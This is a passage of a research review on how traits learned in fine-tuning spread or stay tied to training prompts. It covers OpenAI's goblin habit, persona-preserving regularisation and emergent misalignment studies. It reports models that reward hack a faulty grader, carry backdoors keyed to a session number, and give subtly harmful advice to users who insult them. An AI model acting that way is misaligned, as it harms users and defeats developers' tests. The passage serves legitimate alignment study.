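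To find the cause, OpenAI compared model answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

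The same proportional increase can be very different in absolute terms. For example, with invented rates, a rise from 2% to 6% under the Nerdy prompt and a rise from 0.02% to 0.06% without it are both threefold. The goblins could therefore spread to other prompts and still be concentrated under the Nerdy prompt.

From these measurements, OpenAI inferred that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other prompts, and that a feedback loop could then have reinforced it. In this loop, the reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the words more common still. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, but OpenAI describes no comparison model trained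 without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers. Something else in the same training could therefore have raised both rates, and the feedback loop's contribution is unknown.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent. The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that this leak was unusually easy to notice because a text search for a single noun finds it. A change in how a model interprets ambiguous questions could spread the same way unnoticed.

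### Conditionalisation

Some traits spread much less than others beyond the prompt they were trained under. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls a trait conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait much more strongly when the pattern is present than under a varied set of prompts without it. The pattern can be unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, training under a fixed but irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed some traits when that prompt was absent. In another, where the training answers were in capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run on a small model.

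Traits vary in how strongly they are tied to the prompt they were trained under, and even a strongly tied trait can appear without it. Mentions of goblins were strongly tied to the Nerdy prompt, but a third of them came from responses without that personality.

Conditionalisation ties a trait to the training prompt, and whether this helps depends on the trait. If a model is meant to learn to speak French but does so only under that prompt, the trainer has failed to teach the desired trait. When the trait is undesired, ordinary tests can miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models that were misaligned only when a prompt resembled their training data. Tan and colleagues suggest that conditionalisation may also be part of how inoculation prompts work, and this possibility makes experiments on those prompts harder to interpret.

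Models can also learn to respond to cues that no developer intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces several such cues in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested.

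Another part of the data contains about 250 corrections of false claims, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the team removed the corrections from the training data, or added examples that accept true claims, models made fewer false denials. This is causal evidence that the model had learned to respond to the form of the question rather than to whether the claim was true.

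### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why some training prompts confine a trait and others don't. In their account, the default persona influences a model's answers under every system prompt, even one that asks for a different character (a "local persona"). Fine-tuning therefore changes the default persona when the training prompt brings out a persona close to it, and the trait spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a distant persona, fine-tuning mostly changes that local persona.

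In the small experiment that motivated the idea, the group fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. When they then added a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

To measure how far a trait spreads, Zhao and colleagues define the narrowness of a model trained under the system prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ as

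$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s).$$

$B(s)$ is how strongly the trained model shows the trait under prompt $s$, usually measured as the share of its answers that express it. $S_{\text{off}}$ is the set of test prompts other than the training prompt, excluding any that ask for the trait. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and in 10% under the others, its narrowness is 50 percentage points.

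A low narrowness can also mean that the model hardly learned the trait. Rates of 90% under the training prompt and 45% under other prompts give a narrowness of 45, while rates of 10% and 5% give only 5, although the trait is half as common under other prompts in both cases. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar problem with topics, where less transfer often just reflects weaker learning. Narrowness is therefore most informative alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

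The group trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours under 15 system prompts each, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were:

- mentioning goblins;
- reasoning briefly about mathematics problems;
- praising users for their answers to arithmetic questions, which were correct in training and wrong in the test;
- reward hacking, by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

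The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", several characters such as an angel and an amnesiac, and a string of random text.

Before any fine-tuning, the group measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. With $\mu_\ell(s)$ for the average at layer $\ell$ and $s_\emptyset$ for the default prompt, which adds no system message, the distance is

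$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of nine middle layers. A prompt that leaves the direction of the average activation unchanged has a distance of zero.

Traits trained under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Distance therefore accounts for about half the variance for Qwen and a third for Llama, so much of the difference between prompts has other causes. The rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the distance to compare training prompts with each other, not to predict how far a trait will spread.

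The correlation also doesn't establish that personas are responsible. Unlike a persona vector for a single trait, this distance includes everything about a prompt that changes the activations, such as its length or vocabulary. The random text describes no character but still has a distance. A simpler explanation is that an unusual prompt is easy for the model to distinguish from others, so it makes a good cue for when to show the trait.

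### Patching the prompt and the assistant header

Zhao and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the input the trained behaviour depends on changes made by fine-tuning. This method copies activations from one model into another as both process the same text. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, and checked whether the behaviour weakened. They did this at the system prompt, which differs between contexts, and at the assistant header, the few tokens that mark the start of the model's answer and are the same in every context.

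In models where goblin mentions stayed confined to the training prompt, patching the system prompt greatly reduced them, while patching the header did little. The pattern was reversed in the model trained as "a helpful assistant", where goblin mentions spread widely. Patching the header at layer 16 also reduced reward hacking learned under the same prompt from 72% to 46%. Across the models trained on these two behaviours, the less a behaviour spread beyond its training prompt, the more it depended on the system prompt and the less on the header.

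Because patching is an intervention, it shows that the model uses these activations to produce the behaviour. Linking the activations to two kinds of persona requires a further inference. The header's tokens are the same under every prompt, but their activations also depend on the preceding text, so they can carry information about the system prompt as well as about a shared default persona. A model would also depend more on the system prompt if it used the prompt as a cue, whether or not it represented the prompt as a character.

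### Bringing a prompt closer to the default persona

If closeness to the default persona makes traits spread, changing that closeness should change how far they spread. Zhao and colleagues first changed it indirectly, by training a model in two stages. They taught it a behaviour under the default prompt, then taught it the same behaviour or another one under a different prompt.

When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. The underlying rates show that the fall has two sources:

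| Training | Goblin mentions under the second-stage prompt | Goblin mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage taught the model to mention goblins in 46.4% of its answers under other prompts, which accounts for most of the final rate. The second stage added 21.6 points, though without the first stage it produced a rate of only 0.4% under those prompts. So the same training spread much further in a model that already had the habit by default. For reward hacking, narrowness fell from 51.0 to 5.8, but the second stage added only 6.5 points to the 64.5% that the first had produced under other prompts.

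Training the two stages on different behaviours avoids this direct teaching. After a first stage on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4, and narrowness fell by varying amounts in every other pair. The goblin stage had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona, which may explain the fall. Spillover could also explain it, since a first stage that raised sycophancy under every prompt would reduce its narrowness too.

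Training without character prompts may also weaken a model's response to them. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics and tested how consistently it could play a role. Its score fell from 3.19 to 2.53 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and to 3.06 with reinforcement learning. Adding varied character prompts to the reinforcement learning raised the score to 3.41. If training under the default prompt makes a model's characters more alike, a trait learned as one character would spread more easily to the others.

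Zhao and colleagues also moved prompts towards the default persona directly. They trained the model, under a given prompt, to reproduce the answers it would have given to 8,000 web texts under the default prompt. They then taught it a behaviour under the same prompt as before. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For comparison, they matched the "playful mentor" prompt to other characters, and in one control they matched two characters, an echo and an amnesiac, that played no part in the later training:

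| First stage | Distance of playful mentor from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful mentor matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
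| Echo matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the web texts taught none of the three behaviours and matching to the default had the largest effect on all of them. The reward hacking result is the clearest, since narrowness disappeared after matching to the default and rose in the control. For sycophancy, the control lowered narrowness by 9.1 points, so nearly half of the 20.4-point fall could come from extra training of any kind. For goblins, matching removed 94% of the distance but only 17% of the narrowness, so something other than distance must have kept the behaviour confined to its training prompt.

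The playful-mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues' small model, trained to mention goblins under this prompt, mostly did so only there, whereas OpenAI's models also mentioned them under other prompts. The training was very different, since Zhao and colleagues made one pass through a fixed dataset and OpenAI used reinforcement learning across several model releases. The two-stage result suggests how OpenAI's feedback loop could have increased the spread. Once reused answers had taught the default persona to mention goblins, the effect of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt may have spread more easily to other prompts. This is speculation, but it would be simple to test on an open model.

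### A penalty that preserves the default persona

The same idea suggests a way to stop a trait from spreading, which is to hold the default persona still while training under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. For supervised fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i).$$

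$L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the training examples under the training prompt. For each of $N$ user messages, $P_i$ is the original model's distribution over possible answers under the default prompt, and $Q_i$ is the distribution of the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The model can therefore change freely under the training prompt but pays for any change under the default one.

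Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins or to reward hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which usually lets traits spread. In Qwen, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. It also cut Qwen's reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. More remained in Llama, where reward hacking fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. Adding answers that the original model wrote under the default prompt to the training data worked about as well as the penalty.

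The penalty was applied only under the default prompt, but it also reduced the traits under prompts it didn't cover, such as one for a noir detective. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts this result. But the penalty may instead have taught the model that the training prompt is the cue for the trait, by showing it what to do when that prompt is missing, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

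This version of the method is of little use to a trainer who wants French but not capitals, because the penalty applies to every change to the default persona and would tend to confine both. It also leaves the undesired trait fully available under the training prompt, and can make a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) more precise. The group trained Llama on risky financial advice under a system prompt containing a session number. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time when the session number was present and 48.8% when it was absent. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%.

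In reinforcement learning, the results were more selective. The group trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any solution that supplied its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The penalty now has a weight $w$ and the two models in the opposite order:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i).$$

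$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss under the training prompt. The group estimates the divergence by having the current model write answers under the default prompt and comparing the two models' token probabilities on each answer.

The order matters when training makes a model often do something the original almost never did. Suppose there are only two possible answers, an honest one and an exploit, and the trained model chooses the exploit half the time. If the original chose it 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.64 in the first order and 1.61 in the second. If the original chose it 0.01% of the time, the first rises only to 0.69, but the second rises to 3.91. The second order therefore penalises a new exploit heavily and small improvements to ordinary solutions only lightly.

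The group tested each model under the training prompt and three others, one of which told it not to exploit the grader:

| Training | Accuracy, average over four prompts | Reward hacking, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With a penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| With a penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

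A conventional penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point under the training prompt, also stopped the hacking, but it lost most of the accuracy gain that the penalty under the default prompt kept. An inoculation prompt reduced hacking less than either penalty, leaving rates of 23 to 45%. The penalty under the default prompt doesn't need a finely tuned weight. At a fifth of the usual weight, hacking stayed at or below 0.7%, except when the test prompt described the loophole and invited the model to use it.

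Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty doesn't apply. In supervised fine-tuning, the trait had survived under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because supervised examples teach the behaviour directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to happen to find an exploit before the grader can reward it, and the penalty makes that less likely. If so, the method works in this case by preventing the model from learning the exploit, rather than by confining it to a local persona.

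The evidence for both versions comes from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained with LoRA adapters, and only the smaller one went through reinforcement learning. The accuracy gain of about five points amounts to seven of the 150 test problems, averaged over three training runs. The exploit was also an easy case, because the original model never used it. By contrast, a model that already flatters users fairly often could flatter them more without incurring much of this penalty, so a reward that encouraged flattery might still change the default persona.

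## Training on harmless and harmful datasets together or in sequence

Zhao and colleagues mostly confined mentions of goblins to one system prompt by adding the original model's ordinary answers to the training data. Developers often create similar mixtures unintentionally, because post-training data comes from many sources and a few harmful examples are likely to end up among many more harmless ones, or to come before them. On standard tests, the harmless examples often seem to cancel the effect of the harmful ones, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether they really do.

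### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

In one of their experiments, every recipe for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked each model the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used to measure emergent misalignment, and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea.

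After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user asked about ways to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked about guests at a seafood dinner party. The user didn't ask for a recipe in any of these questions, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models trained only on insecure code do worse than the original on that test.

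The separation was weaker in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. The two kinds of example were also unusually easy to tell apart, because the dataset had no safe fish recipes. Adding some would show how reliably fish has to predict poison for the separation to hold.

The group also mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary chat, for which GPT-4.1 had written helpful answers. They asked the eight questions with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string:

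| Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost normal without the coding prompt. With the prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only 2.7 percentage points. Other coding cues also brought out misalignment, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

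These averages come from at least three training runs per mixture, but results differed widely between questions. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, for example, misalignment under the coding prompt could fall as the share of insecure code rose. To check this, the group trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. A developer who tests only a few questions could therefore mistake the more harmful of two mixtures for the safer one.

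The kind of harmless data matters as well as the amount. In the mixtures of Wang and colleagues, secure and insecure code answered the same kinds of request, and GPT-4o became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure. When the harmless data was chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even with 90% insecure code, although Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge. Chat probably helps more because, unlike secure code, it resembles the test questions, which shows the model how to answer them, and differs in format from the coding requests, which lets the model tell when to behave badly.

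A trainer can also add a feature that distinguishes the two datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues put one tag before 3,000 requests answered with insecure code and another before 3,000 answered with secure code. After training on both, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions that carried the first tag. The second tag didn't make the model any better aligned than usual. This was a small replication with one training run, so the size of the effect is less reliable than the overall pattern.

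### General and cue-dependent harm

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning has two effects. It makes the model more harmful in general, and it makes the model more harmful when certain features of the training prompts are present. The invented model of bad medical advice from earlier can show how harmless data affects each one. In a simplified form, the score for a harmful answer is

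$$z = z_0 + b + t\,w,$$

and $\Phi(z)$ turns it into a rate. Here $t$ is 1 for prompts that look like the insecure-code data and 0 for all others, $b$ is the general disposition to do harm, and $w$ is the part that needs a coding cue.

If the dataset contains only insecure code, $t$ is always 1, so training raises $b$ and $w$ equally. Suppose $z_0$ is −3 and both weights reach 1.5. The model then gives harmful answers to 7% of ordinary questions and 50% of questions in a coding format. If the training data also includes harmless chat, each chat example has $t = 0$ and pushes $b$ down without affecting $w$. The model can fit both kinds of example if $b$ stays at zero and $w$ rises to 3. It then gives harmful answers to about 0.1% of ordinary questions, but still to 50% of those in a coding format.

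When chat training comes afterwards instead, the model starts it with both weights at 1.5. The chat examples bring $b$ back to zero and leave $w$ unchanged, so the rates are 0.1% for ordinary questions and 7% for those in a coding format. The 7% rate is lower than with mixing because this stage has no harmful examples to strengthen $w$.

### Training on harmless examples afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also tested this order, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Under the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In one of the trained models, the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

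As in the invented model, much less misalignment remained than after mixing the datasets. The order of training probably explains the difference, because chat made up only about 63% of all the examples here, compared with 80% in the mixture that left GPT-4o's misalignment at 22.3%. Misalignment also fell more steeply than in the invented model. Real chat and coding requests share some features, so training on chat probably also weakens part of the cue-dependent harm.

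The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, and when the chat prompts came from a different dataset, Alpaca. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 chat examples.

Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that realignment was quick and easy. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour didn't fully return to its original level within 180 steps.

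The two studies agree about ordinary questions, which Wang and colleagues used to measure realignment. Dubiński and colleagues added a coding prompt, which revealed the remaining misalignment. Consistent with this, the model that Wang and colleagues realigned with secure code went on to write less insecure code than the one they realigned with health advice. They suggest that good examples from the original domain reverse more of the original change, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its spread. In the invented model, secure code has $t = 1$, so it lowers both $b$ and $w$. Giving the model realigned with secure code the same coding prompt would check this directly.

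If this explanation is right, the best data for repairing a model resembles the data that harmed it, and a developer may not know what data that was. The remaining misalignment can also be much larger than 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to reward hack and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions.

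Differences in answer length, which distorted the first results of *An Emergent Mirage*, can also make realignment look more lasting than it is. About 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to protect Qwen2.5-14B from another round of risky advice, but the protection disappeared once answer lengths were matched. The paper is less clear about how quickly realignment happens, because its abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared with matched lengths, while its results still describe realignment soon after the data changed.

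The training method also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several ways of making models unsafe and then safe again. Realignment worked about equally well on models made unsafe with LoRA and some similar methods. But it occasionally made a model less safe when the harmful training had used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, or IA3, which trains only a small set of scaling factors.

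### Accidental cues in post-training data

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to test because they had chosen the harmful data. In ordinary post-training, cues arise by accident. Murray and colleagues call such training "chunky" because developers assemble the data from chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A chunk often has its own vocabulary or formatting, and the model can learn to show different behaviours depending on these features. The link between formal words and unrequested code in Tülu 3 is one example.

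Another example involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets and in 0.07% of those in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra that the model cannot run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning made Tülu 3 use SymPy 50% more often. It made up the library's output, which was often wrong, so its accuracy fell. This habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

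The team also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which often ask for a one-word answer. The rewritten questions didn't ask for short answers, but the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B had different training data and its results changed only slightly, so it is unlikely that the new wording was simply harder to understand.

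These experiments show that the formatting changes the behaviour, but the evidence linking the behaviour to particular training data is partly correlational. The team tested that link directly in a few cases. For example, Tülu 3 often ends answers to two-part mathematics questions with "I hope it is correct", which appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it.

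Mixing a small set of examples into a much larger dataset doesn't necessarily keep its effects small. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples teach the model that the research institute Ai2 created it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Sets of examples can also affect each other. The 250 or so corrections that taught the model to deny true claims about inventions belong to a dataset of about 11,000 examples of pushing back against users. When the rest of that dataset was removed from the mixture, models denied fewer of these claims, so the corrections had more effect alongside other examples that taught a similar behaviour in different formats.

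Later training stages strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but usually didn't remove them. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had them. The team found similar failures in commercial models, whose training data they couldn't inspect. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, then gave 13 as the correct sum.

A cue can have less effect when other conversation comes before it. Tülu 3 denied fewer true claims when the question about an invention followed earlier exchanges, even when those exchanges were themselves examples of denials. The team's explanation is that the training examples had no preceding conversation, so adding one made the prompt less like them. A test with short, isolated questions can therefore give a different result from a long conversation about the same subject.

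### Stories about other characters

Two datasets can also differ in who shows the behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short synthetic stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary chats. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the model writes one, so the assistant itself never shows the behaviour.

One dataset had 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of the stories in each group, someone told the character not to do something. The helpful characters then began to talk about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on these stories, then chatted with it and told it not to do something. It showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. These figures are averages that include models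 trained with the two animals swapped, so the difference doesn't come from bees being easier to learn.

The paper calls this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smallest when the rival character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. In that case, the rates were about 30% for the helper's habit and 20% for the help-seeker's.

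The model had learned both habits. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'. In another experiment, one character was an ordinary helper and the other was sarcastic, ended replies in French and used lists. The more of these features system prompts gave the assistant, the more it usually showed the sarcastic character's habit and the less it showed the helper's.

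Helpful and dismissive characters probably differed in other ways too, such as their tone or their part in the story. A more tightly controlled experiment changed only the name of a university, which appeared on objects such as a character's cup or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters linked to elite universities, such as Yale, 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to less prestigious ones. Nobody had trained the assistant to identify with a university, so a developer would struggle to predict which characters it will resemble in this sense.

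Harmful traits also carried over. In a set of 6,000 stories, 100 (1.7%) showed a helper who gave good advice until someone insulted them, then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the rest, the helpers' companions were polite and the helpers always gave good advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where a simulated user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

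Some of that 16% may not be sabotage. A model might withdraw good advice because the user seems unhappy with it, which would be closer to sycophancy. To rule this out, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a past allergic reaction to naproxen, later insults the assistant, then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is the unsafe choice because it is related to naproxen. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories made almost no unsafe recommendations. With 2,000 sabotage stories, it made them to rude users 8.4 to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Kimi-K2.6 made them 3.2 to 21.5% of the time with only 100. The evidence that stories can teach sabotage is therefore strong for 2,000 sabotage stories, but for the 1.7% mixture it depends on the model and the test.

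Preferences carried over even when no character stated them. In 4,000 other stories, helpers gave good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional problems, but their body language suggested that they enjoyed one and disliked the other. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on different versions of the narration and had it choose between tasks:

| Attitude in the stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
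|---|---|---|
| Likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The second column shows results for tasks that appeared in none of the stories. Liking spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, but disliking spreadsheets had little effect.

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons why these results may conflict with the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues. First, a third-person story about a human isn't direct evidence of which character the assistant is, because the assistant only tells the story. Second, the model is unlikely to have learned a character in pre-training that suddenly talks about bees, so training would have no existing persona to select.

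The paper's alternative explanation is that a habit learned in one internal state carries over to similar states. Training teaches the model to talk about bees when it is in the state that arises when someone tells a helpful character not to do something. A similar state arises when a user says the same thing to a helpful assistant, so the model talks about bees then too. In early experiments, the habits carried over no more strongly with AI characters than with human ones, which suggests that a character's conduct matters more than whether it is a machine.

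The results still fit part of the Persona Selection Model, since they suggest that the assistant shares representations with human characters. But they challenge the idea that training only changes how likely each character is, and not how the characters behave. In the Bayesian version of the model, the stories would also have to change how a helpful character behaves, $P(y \mid x, H)$. The assistant would then change because it is one of the helpful characters.

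It is unclear how much ordinary fiction affects a model in this way. The stories were synthetic and repeated the same pattern thousands of times. Some simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with general chat data, but in a base model the effect became much weaker in mixtures that resembled pre-training text.

### What separate datasets keep apart

Fine-tuning examples aren't normally labelled with the dataset they came from, so a model can keep two behaviours apart only by using differences in the text, such as subject, format or kind of character. Training on separate harmless data often keeps harmful behaviour out of ordinary conversations, which is an improvement, but it doesn't confine the harm to the original task. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

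Users can also supply a cue without knowing it, for example by asking for an answer in a code template. Developers therefore need to test a model with prompts that imitate each of its training datasets, as well as with standard questions. Developers who can identify the harmful examples well enough to write such tests may be able to remove those examples before training.

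## Separating traits by filtering or rewriting the data

Filtering is meant to remove an undesired trait from the data before a model can learn it. A developer scores every example for the trait, which can be done with a word search, a language-model judge or the model's own activations. The developer then drops the examples that score above a threshold or replaces their answers. The developer can also use the scores to choose which training prompt each example gets.

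Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples show the trait, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Dropping everything it flags removes 475 good examples and leaves 50 bad ones, about 0.6% of the remaining data. Even that may be too many, since Tülu 3 learned who created it from a tiny share of its training data. If every answer shows both traits, as with capitalised French, the developer has to rewrite the answers instead of filtering them.

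### Scoring data with persona vectors

Some examples push a model towards a trait without visibly showing it, so a judge that reads the text will miss them. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues score an example by the activations it produces in the model before training. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, they also have the model write its own answer $\hat{y}$, and compute the projection difference

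$$\Delta P(x, y) = \frac{\left(\bar{h}(x, y) - \bar{h}(x, \hat{y})\right) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over an answer. The dataset's score is the average over all examples. With the invented vector (3, 4) from earlier, activations of (3, 3) on the training answer and (2, 1) on the model's own answer give (21 − 10)/5 = 2.2.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer removes much of the prompt's effect. For example, a question about a crime can raise the "evil" projection regardless of the answer. The subtraction also gives flattering answers a low score if the model already flatters users just as much, because training on them would do little to make it more flattering.

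The dataset scores predicted well which of the group's fine-tuning datasets would make a model malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. The group then scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models, and trained separately on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples and a random selection. The highest-scoring examples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the lowest-scoring usually produced less. This held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so scoring by projection detects something that such a filter misses.

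That experiment trained on the selected examples, not on the data left after removing them. It is good evidence that the score ranks examples correctly, but it doesn't show that removing the worst ones would protect a model.

The method also finds only traits that someone thought to look for. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used eight persona vectors to compare their "instructed" false-fact answers, which caused more misalignment, with their "immersive" ones, which caused less. Sycophancy was the only trait on which the instructed answers scored higher for all seven facts they checked, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The team doubts that even this difference is a clean sign of the misalignment.

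### Dropping examples and replacing them

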